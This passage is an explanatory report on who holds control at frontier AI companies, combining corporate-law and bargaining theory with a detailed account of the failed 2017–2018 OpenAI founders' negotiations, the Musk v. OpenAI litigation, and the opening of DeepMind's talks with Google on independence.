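# Who decides at frontier AI companies: shared control, stalled negotiations and conflicts of interest

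## Who controls an AI company, and why shared control can stall

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary DeepMind), Meta and xAI are the best known. People inside these companies decide whether to train a larger model, how long to test it, whether to release it and when to withdraw it. Several groups influence those decisions. Shareholders provide capital and elect directors. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Executives run the company's daily operations, and research leaders often know better than anyone above them what a new model can do. At some developers, a nonprofit organisation or a trust chooses some or all of the directors. Cloud companies supply the computing power, and skilled staff can leave for a rival.

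Some of these groups hold decision rights, the formal power under law, charter or contract to make or block a given decision. Others hold de facto power, which comes from supplying what the company needs, regardless of the charter. Much of the confusion about who "controls" an AI company comes from treating these two kinds of power as the same.

### Shareholders, directors and votes

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, a US state whose corporate law many large companies choose. Under that law, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large contracts and can order a product withheld. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document), but they do not run the business. A shareholder who objects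 to the release of a model therefore cannot directly forbid it, though one with enough votes can replace the directors who allowed it.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which bind anyone who holds power on behalf of others. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put a private interest ahead of the company's (the duty of loyalty). According to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), an introduction by the law firm Akin Gump, directors have traditionally had to maximise value for stockholders.

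Shareholders' voting power need not match their share of the capital. Suppose a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and each of those ten carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder then has 100 of 190 votes, about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the capital, and can elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects. A charter can separate votes from money even further. Anthropic created a class of shares with the power to elect directors but only a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel on the design.

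### Nonprofits, trusts and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors may not take a share of its earnings. It can, however, control a for-profit company, which lets it raise money from investors while keeping the final say. A scholar of nonprofit governance notes in The Conversation (2026) that investors in such a company typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board because a seat would create a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI's for-profit company but appoints every member of the company's board, according to the same article. Its share of the profits is therefore a poor measure of its power, and the scholar's conclusion that the nonprofit has given up nearly three quarters of its control does not follow from the size of its stake.

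Trustees can play a similar role. In an ordinary trust they manage property for named beneficiaries, while in a purpose trust, the form Anthropic adopted, they manage it for a stated aim. The property can be shares that elect directors.

The public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter, changes the duties of the board itself. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. This lets directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom requires them to. They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, and they satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would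 approve". A board could hold back a profitable model for six months of safety tests, or release it after a week, and probably defend either choice.

Enforcement is narrower still. Only stockholders may sue over the balancing duty, and only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $100 billion the threshold is thus $2 billion of stock, and a stock-market listing would lower it a thousandfold. Customers, neighbours and employees without shares have no claim under this provision. The company must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require that. (The Conversation's scholar describes an annual report to the public, which is more than the Delaware Code demands.)

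### Power without a vote

By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI without a seat on the nonprofit's board. A scholar writing in The Conversation concludes that Microsoft lacked the power to help steer the venture. That is a fair description of its decision rights, but a developer that needs another few billion dollars next year has to consider what its largest financier wants, even if that financier has no vote.

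Suppliers of computing power also have leverage. Training a frontier model occupies an enormous number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a developer cannot quickly move the job to another supplier. Staff have leverage too. A board may have every right to dismiss a chief executive, but it could lose most of the company's researchers if they would leave with that person. Research leaders have a less visible influence, because the board usually learns what a model can do from people who report to the executives.

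De facto power has limits that decision rights do not. It depends on a threat that generally hurts whoever carries it out. A cloud supplier that cuts off a developer loses a customer, and an engineer who resigns may forfeit shares. De facto power also shifts with the market, even when a company's charter stays the same. A developer with three eager suppliers is in a stronger bargaining position than a developer with one.

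### Deadlock, and whom it favours

A veto holder is someone who must consent before a change can be made. The idea comes from political science. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) used "veto players" to compare parliaments and presidencies. He argued that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally.

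In an invented example, an executive and a safety committee must both approve any change to the length of testing before a release. The executive's ideal is two weeks, the committee's is ten, and each prefers lengths closer to its ideal. If the current rule is four weeks, any change would be worse for one of them, so the rule stays. If the current rule is one week, both would prefer anything between one and three weeks, so the rule can change. The result then depends on who makes the proposal, a point that the textbook chapter *Veto Players* stresses. The executive would propose two weeks, the committee would propose almost three, and the other side would accept in either case.

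Adding a third veto holder, a research director whose ideal is six weeks of testing, changes nothing, because any rule that the executive and the committee both prefer to the present one also suits the director. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". An investor who wants no testing at all, however, would block every increase from the present one week. How much of a check an approval form provides therefore depends less on the number of signatories than on whether any of them wants something the others do not.

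Deadlock occurs when no option can get the consents it needs, so the existing arrangement continues by default. That default always suits someone, so deadlock is not neutral. Suppose two officers disagree about whether a model is safe to release. If both must approve the release, the model stays in the laboratory, but if the release goes ahead unless both agree to halt it, the model goes on the market. The officers' opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases, so whoever wrote the rule has settled the outcome. Tsebelis makes the general point that whether an observer should like stability depends on whether they like the status quo, and he remarks that people often overlook this.

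A contract can also change what happens if the parties fail to agree. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form. If the parties to that conversion had not reached an agreement, OpenAI would have kept its old structure but taken on a large debt.

### Why a worthwhile deal can fail

Veto theory is a way to work out whether any change would satisfy all the parties, taking their wishes as given. It does not explain why people fail to reach a deal that all of them would prefer to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fail to reach such deals, given that war is destructive and some settlement should therefore leave both sides better off than fighting.

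Fearon's example is two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player on average. This is each player's fallback, or what they get if the negotiation fails, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. A should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B should concede any share below *p* + *b*. The range between those limits is the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*. Fearon concludes that rational parties rarely lack an acceptable deal, and looks for what stops them from reaching one.

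**Private information.** Suppose an AI venture is worth 100 to its two founders if they stay together. One believes she could leave and build something worth 60 to her, and the other values leaving at 55. Together they need at least 115 to stay, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

If both estimates are right, the founders should part, because they create more apart than together. But the estimates may be incompatible. Suppose each founder expects to hire the same research team, which is worth 40 to whoever gets it. Only one of them can, so with even odds the fallbacks are really worth 40 and 35. That leaves 25 to share if they stay together, but they split up because neither can see it. In Fearon's version, two states both feel certain of victory, so each values the fight at $80 and the bargaining range disappears.

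The two sides can't simply compare notes, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Some facts also lose their value once disclosed. Fearon cites the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, which Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan's confidence rested partly on good intelligence and a sound plan of attack, and it could not explain the plan to the Russians without spoiling it. A founder who has quietly secured a rival financier faces a similar problem.

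Fearon argues that only private information can explain such disagreements between rational people, because those with the same facts should reach the same estimate. But he concedes that limited human judgement may matter more in practice. This matters a lot for AI companies, where two founders can read the same research results and honestly disagree by a factor of ten about what the company will be worth in five years.

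In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer bargaining over one indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of possible values for the other. They proved that if the two ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure, however clever, can secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

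They also calculated the smallest possible loss from bargaining when each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. One procedure that achieves this has both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. If a controlling stake is worth 50 to its owner and 70 to a would-be buyer, on a scale of 0 to 100, then in equilibrium the owner asks for about 58 and the buyer offers 55. No sale takes place, though both would have gained at a price of 60. On these assumptions, seven in sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost.

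The proof covers two parties who trade one object for money, and its conclusion no longer holds if both know from the outset that a deal is worthwhile. A dispute over a company's mission is more complicated. Still, economists apply the lesson widely. Figueroa (2026) studies negotiations over several assets at once in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* and treats private information as a serious obstacle in bargaining generally, citing mergers and labour contracts among other examples.

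A deal can also fail because of a **commitment problem**, even when both sides have all the relevant information. In a second venture, worth 100, Ana's fallback is 40 and Ben's is 30, so a split of 55 to Ana and 45 to Ben would leave both better off. But the plan makes Ana chief executive with a majority of the votes, and Ben must bring his patents and his team into the company. After two years, his fallback will have dropped to 10. Ana could then issue new shares, replace the board and leave him with 11, and he would have to accept. Ben foresees this, so he values the promised 45 at about 11 and takes his 30 instead. Together they get 70 instead of 100. This can happen even if Ana is honest and would gladly bind herself to the original split if she could.

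Fearon shows how a shift in power can make fighting rational even when both sides agree about who is stronger. Let the rising side's chance of winning go from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in every later period, let *c* be the declining side's cost of fighting, and let δ (between 0 and 1) be the weight both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. The declining side does better to fight at once whenever δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − δ)². Fearon writes that it fears a future attack less than the peace it would have to accept later. The problem is worst when the two sides are negotiating over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, in part because Finnish leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there. Board seats and voting shares are sources of power in a company, so a small concession may decide who writes the rules later.

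Founders, unlike states, have courts above them, so contracts can often solve the problem inside a company. Ben could demand cash in advance, or a veto over new shares. But courts can enforce only what the parties wrote down, and whoever holds the votes can amend a charter. Soon after Delaware's PBC law took effect, Alexander (2014), in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*, examined how far a company could make its public purpose binding on a later buyer. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to Morley and colleagues' description of the original terms. They called this a failsafe for investors, but anyone relying on the trust to outlast a dispute with investors would see it as a gap.

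**Goods that are hard to divide.** Most companies have one chief executive, so if two founders each insist on the post, there is no obvious compromise. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains much, because people can usually pay the loser, trade the post for something else or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The chief executive's job fits this argument fairly well. Founders could agree that one will lead for three years and then hand over to the other, but the plan could fail at the handover because the incumbent will by then have appointed the senior staff and won the investors' confidence.

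### Conflicts of interest

All of this assumes that each party bargains for its own side. A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a private stake pulls against their duty. An investor who wants profit and a nonprofit that wants caution have opposed interests, which each may pursue openly, but their disagreement alone does not create a conflict of interest.

Equity is the most common source of conflicts of interest. A director who holds a thousandth of a company worth $500 billion has $500 million at stake, and if delaying a release would lower the company's value by 2 per cent, a vote for delay costs that director $10 million. Shares also give their holder a reason to avoid disasters, but only those that would lower the share price, and harm to outsiders may not. Under Delaware's PBC provisions, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict in balancing profit against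 the public benefit, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation.

Overlapping board seats create a different problem, because someone who sits on both a nonprofit's board and the board of the company it controls has to supervise their own decisions. According to The Conversation, all but one of the directors on OpenAI's two boards served on both in early 2026. In Tsebelis's terms, a second board made up of the same people is an absorbed veto player. It can add a formality, and perhaps a different legal duty, but hardly an independent opinion.

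Some investors are also suppliers or competitors. A cloud company may own shares in a developer, sell it computing power and train models of its own. As a shareholder it wants the developer to prosper, as a supplier it wants the developer to spend heavily, and as a competitor it may prefer the developer's next model to arrive late. An ordinary minority shareholder can generally vote as it likes, so the cloud company breaches no duty by voting with these mixed motives. But if one of its executives joins the developer's board, that executive has a conflict of interest, because a director owes loyalty to the developer.

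Conflicts of interest also make it less safe to assume that negotiators will want a mutually beneficial deal. Fearon deliberately leaves aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. A chief executive whose personal fortune depends on winning a boardroom fight may reasonably choose to fight, even if the company would lose more than either side could gain.

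## OpenAI's founders fail to agree on control, 2017–2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a software engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher from Google. By the summer of 2017 these four agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, but they could not agree on who would control it. The talks collapsed in September, and Musk left the following February.

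Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public. OpenAI (2024) published others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a blog post defending its position. Both sides had reason to choose messages that helped their case, and the founders did much of their bargaining in calls and meetings.

### The price of computing power

In November 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan under which the nonprofit's board would consist of Musk, Sutskever and Altman, plus two outsiders elected by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not "seem optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

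Because the founders chose a nonprofit, Musk's donations gave him de facto power but no extra votes. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* puts those donations at $38 million. Brockman and Sutskever also had leverage, because they ran the technical work and could take their skills elsewhere. During the talks, Brockman pointed out that Sutskever had given up millions in potential earnings at Google.

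In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he asked for the number of graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train AI models, to be increased from 600 to 5,000. He estimated this would cost at most $12 million to buy, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, with less than $10 billion in hardware.

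Donors could have covered the coming year's costs of about $18 million, but the founders were negotiating over a much larger future organisation and a technology that might give its owner enormous power.

On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk had said a nonprofit was the right choice early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They were also discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. Eight days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, in 2018 become a for-profit combining research and hardware, and later turn into a government project.

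On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote to the others that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

### Seven open questions

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, spoke with Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August. On 28 August she sent Musk seven questions that they still wanted to settle: who would control the company at first, how long that control would last, how much time Musk would give, how he would spend it, how much control a given amount of time should earn, how to divide the equity, and how much money to raise.

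Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk run the company at the start. Zilis thought they would accept him having near-full control if he worked five to ten hours a week, or less control if he worked less. They feared that someone who was rarely there would lack the context to make good decisions. They also wondered whether everyone else, perhaps including a wider board, could overrule him in an extreme case if they all disagreed with him.

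Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control over AGI. Power had to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million, because they expected a data centre alone to cost that much. Zilis suggested $200 million to $1 billion.

Musk replied seven minutes later, calling the message "very annoying" and telling Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. Her list covered money, working hours and control, so it is unclear from his reply which demand annoyed him.

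The talks nevertheless resumed, and by 4 September Zilis and Brockman were discussing a proposal that would always give Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was greater. Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the equity, according to a message that OpenAI attributes to Zilis. OpenAI also says that Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. The company provides no document for that remark.

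On 13 September Musk sent Sutskever a fuller plan for the board. By then the founders' positions were roughly these:

| | Musk | Brockman and Sutskever | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 50–60 per cent | Brockman leaned towards equal shares; Zilis thought each would accept somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's stake | No figure in the messages |
| Board seats | Four, filled by investors among whom he would hold a supermajority | One each, with a guaranteed spread of power after two or three years | One |
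| Chief executive | Wanted the post | Made no claim to it | Wanted the title |
| Musk's time | No commitment in the messages | Five to ten hours a week in return for near-full control | No position in the messages |

If Musk had held 55 per cent, a tenth of his stake would have been 5.5 per cent. An equal split among the four men would have given each 25 per cent. Zilis told Musk that she disagreed with Brockman's preference for equal shares, and called the equity question the most ambiguous of all.

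Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk at first demanded 90 per cent. That does not necessarily contradict the September messages, since Musk could have come down to 50–60 per cent by then.

### How Musk could have kept control of the board

Musk proposed a board that would initially have seven seats. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, initially Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Shares sold in the first investment round would carry the right to appoint the other four, and Musk would hold a supermajority of those shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

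He expected the board to grow to 12 members as investors and independent directors joined over time, and probably to 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. At 16 seats, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. Together with the other three founders, they would have seven votes, no longer a majority.

Anyone beyond the original seven directors could join only if all but one of the sitting directors agreed, which complicated this plan. The table compares the formula that Zilis and Brockman discussed on 4 September with Musk's proposal nine days later.

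| Size of board | Musk's seats, 4 September | Musk's seats, 13 September | Votes needed to add a director under the 13 September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) | 6 |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 4 (50%) | 7 |
| 9 | 3 (33%) | 4 (44%) | 8 |
| 12 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) | 11 |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 15 |

The two versions give Musk the same influence on a board of 16. They differ most at the start, when one gives him three of seven seats and the other gives him four, a majority.

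Musk's four appointees could also have kept the board from growing. Each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his appointees could have blocked an addition, whatever the board's size. On a board of seven, for example, six directors would have had to approve an eighth, including at least three of Musk's four appointees.

His majority would have become a tie at eight directors and disappeared at nine. Expanding the board from seven directors to nine would have taken two votes, and expanding it to 16 would have taken nine. Each vote would have needed the support of at least three of his own appointees.

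Musk did not expect to fill all four of his seats immediately. If the board had consisted only of him and the other three founders, they could have outvoted him and added a director, since three of four votes would have satisfied the rule. But he could have prevented this by filling his remaining seats first. The calculation also assumes that his appointees would have voted with him. Musk thought that boards of sensible people rarely split over an important decision.

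The rule also protected the other founders, because any two of them could have stopped Musk from adding more allies to the board, and removing a director required the same near-unanimous consent. But a stalemate over new members would have left Musk's side with four of the seven votes.

At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he had planned for his control to be diluted. His email of 13 September 2017 is consistent with that plan, but it included no deadline for the dilution and no way for the other founders to force it if he changed his mind.

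Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a handover that did not depend on anyone's later goodwill. A charter could, for example, have cancelled two of Musk's four board seats after three years, even if he objected at the time, leaving five directors, two of them appointed by him. But Musk wanted a majority of both the board and the shares, which would ordinarily have let him amend the charter. The charter would therefore also have had to bar changes to that clause without the other founders' consent.

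Musk's equity posed a further risk. Brockman wondered when, if ever, the company would move to a "traditional board". Under such a board, 55 per cent of the voting shares would have let Musk choose every director, even after his seats were diluted.

### Honest Thoughts

According to OpenAI, the founders came close to accepting Musk's terms. Musk had already told his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, to set up a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which was formed on 15 September. Four days later, while considering their final commitment, Brockman and Sutskever decided that they had made a mistake.

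On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman signed. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they now thought they had been careless about what control of the company might mean for the world.

They objected mainly that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but his behaviour in the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They cited his insistence on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared he would keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended in 2017.

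Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual, so a resignation that might cripple OpenAI in 2017 could be a minor inconvenience ten years later.

They also reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk create one.

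A smaller complaint concerned a conflict of interest. Brockman and Sutskever suspected that if OpenAI went ahead with buying Cerebras, Musk would have Tesla buy it. Tesla had a duty to its shareholders, which could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

The email also criticised Altman. Brockman and Sutskever praised his thinking and credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had not. But they said they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a technical term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and noted that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

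In a June 2015 plan for a laboratory with a separate governance board of five prominent people, Altman suggested that whoever ran the research team probably should not sit on the board. By September 2017 he wanted to be the top executive of a company where he would also be a director. He may have thought that a different organisation needed different rules, but his explanations evidently did not satisfy his colleagues.

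Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had influenced them. They had kept their worries to themselves, too, because they feared losing him and Altman as partners. These admissions make the email somewhat more credible, though Brockman and Sutskever were still trying to persuade its recipients.

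They asked all four men to meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. In a second email he said he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer available.

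### Tesla and Musk's departure

Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman and Sutskever also agreed to continue with it, and understood that they would have to guarantee they would not leave for another project. But Zilis reported on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to decide how much he wished to work with them. He also complained that they had distracted the staff by telling them so much about the negotiations.

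The founders still had no reliable way to pay for computing power. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined campaign could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. By January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but some of OpenAI's safety staff were concerned and Musk refused to support it.

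On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work and had previously worked at OpenAI, sent Musk a count of research papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had submitted 83, and the strongest universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the message to the other founders and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Brockman disagreed. He replied that the count was a poor measure of OpenAI's research because OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He thought the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI, and he reported that reputable people were willing to donate and were even more interested in investing. He also wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit because he thought its fiduciary duty should be to humanity.

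Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". He noted that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, while its parent company had reported a profit of about $20 billion. He thought a for-profit OpenAI might attract investors, but it would have to build products, which would distract it from research, and the investors could push it in the wrong direction. Tesla already had a business, and if OpenAI's researchers helped it develop fully self-driving cars, the revenue could pay for AI research on Google's scale.

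Musk agreed that Tesla was the only path with even a small chance of competing with Google. OpenAI says that he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would grow exponentially, but that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. The plan would have provided money without resolving the objection in "Honest Thoughts", because Musk was Tesla's chief executive.

Musk announced his departure at a staff meeting on 20 February 2018. More than a month later, Zilis reminded him that he was technically still a director and needed to send a one-line resignation. In December 2018, he told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that it had zero chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change in its execution and resources.

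OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, with the nonprofit in control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Three of the nonprofit's eight directors were employees: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This gave the board more formal independence from investors than Musk's plan would have. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

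### Why the talks failed

If the founders meant what they said, they could have made a deal. Brockman and Sutskever would have accepted Musk having near-full control at first, provided he committed enough time, but they insisted that it end after two or three years. Musk wanted control at first and said he would be comfortable with a quarter of the votes later. The founders disagreed about equity, but Brockman and Sutskever offered to give theirs up. However, the founders had no way to ensure that Musk would later go from control to a quarter of the votes.

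This is a commitment problem, the explanation the emails best support. Brockman and Sutskever expected their bargaining position to weaken as the company grew, and they doubted that Musk would then honour his present intentions. Nobody could prove in 2017 how they would behave once they controlled a technology that did not yet exist.

Musk similarly feared that if he spent tens of millions of dollars on their research, they could take what they had learned and start a company without him. He threatened to withhold funding to make them commit to staying, not to make them accept his board plan. Each side was being asked to invest first and then trust the other. A contract could have released Musk's money in stages and ended his board seats on fixed dates, but the emails don't show that anyone proposed this.

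A less charitable interpretation is that Musk wanted permanent control and called it temporary. His demand for a majority of the equity fits this interpretation, as does the rule that let his appointees block new directors. If it is right, no acceptable deal existed, and a better contract would only have revealed the disagreement sooner. Musk's wish to be chief executive is weaker evidence, because he might have wanted the post at first even if he intended to hand it over later. The messages do not establish what he would have done in 2020.

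Private information also played a part. Brockman and Sutskever did not know what Altman wanted, and they hid their own objections for weeks. Their silence helps explain why the disagreement surfaced so late, but it explains the collapse less well, because the negotiation ended within minutes once they said what they thought. Unlike Fearon's bargainers, who exaggerate their strength, Brockman and Sutskever held back their demands because they feared losing their partners.

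Differences in judgement mattered by January 2018, when Musk and Brockman looked at the same paper counts and disagreed about whether OpenAI had a future. But this was four months after the for-profit negotiations broke down in September, so the disagreement helps explain Musk's departure more than the breakdown.

Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, and the job was the only thing at stake that looked hard to divide. The founders could have agreed that the two men would hold it one after the other, especially as Musk said he disliked the work. Brockman and Sutskever treated the dispute mainly as evidence about each man's motives. Giving the job to Altman would not have resolved their concern that Musk would appoint four of the seven board members.

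### Musk v. OpenAI

In October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth about $20 billion, Musk texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had needed too much capital to keep its original structure, and that it had offered Musk equity. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and later sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had used a charity for private gain. The suit also challenged the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025.

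Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026), but only two remained for the trial in Oakland, California, after he dropped his fraud claims just before it. He alleged that the defendants had diverted assets from the charitable purpose for which donors had given them (breach of a charitable trust) and had profited unfairly (unjust enrichment). According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have unilateral control.

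The 2017 emails partly support both sides. Musk discussed a for-profit conversion for weeks, demanded most of the equity and created a company to carry it out, so it is hard to believe that he objected to every for-profit structure. But after the talks collapsed, he made further funding conditional on a commitment from Brockman and Sutskever, and they told Zilis that they would continue with the nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman still wrote that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit. Musk could have relied on these later assurances even if he had earlier favoured a for-profit structure.

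On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under the statutes of limitations, so the court did not decide which interpretation was right. According to International Business Times, jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. OpenAI had sent him its plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019, more than two years before the earliest cut-off, and he sent his "bait and switch" message after the latest one.

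The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings and dismissed the claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the case, the verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether anyone had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). He was right that the jury had not ruled on the substance of his accusations, but the verdict does not support them either.

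A party normally cannot appeal until the court has resolved every claim in a case, and Gonzalez Rogers had reserved Musk's antitrust claims for a later phase. On 19 May Musk asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would have let him appeal at once. When Mondaq wrote its analysis, after 10 August, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

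On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers also appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor. His mandate covers "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment" (quoted in MLex, 2026), which appears to include the claims the jury rejected. A settlement could therefore end the dispute without a court ruling on what the founders promised in 2017. In the remaining phase, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business.

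Two related cases are easy to confuse with this one. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's employees. A judge in San Francisco dismissed that case twice, and xAI gave notice of an appeal in July 2026, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. In the other, an antitrust case in Texas, Musk's companies are suing OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's products. A jury trial in that case is due to begin on 15 March 2027.

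## DeepMind's failed talks with Google on independence, 2014–2021

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sale included a contract meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. Demis Hassabis, who led the laboratory, was trying to prevent such control, even as OpenAI's founders feared that he might one day control AGI alone. DeepMind's leaders later asked for a more independent legal structure, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 without agreeing to one.

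Neither company has published the contract or any draft of the later proposals, so much of the story depends on people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What the founders secured in 2014

Hassabis, a games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg. He spent much of 2013 negotiating its sale to Google. Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, put the price at $600 million.

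According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and he had sketched out a plan for it to pay for its research by designing games. Google offered far more money and computing power, but if it had refused his conditions, he could have carried on without it, which was a better fallback than he would ever have again.

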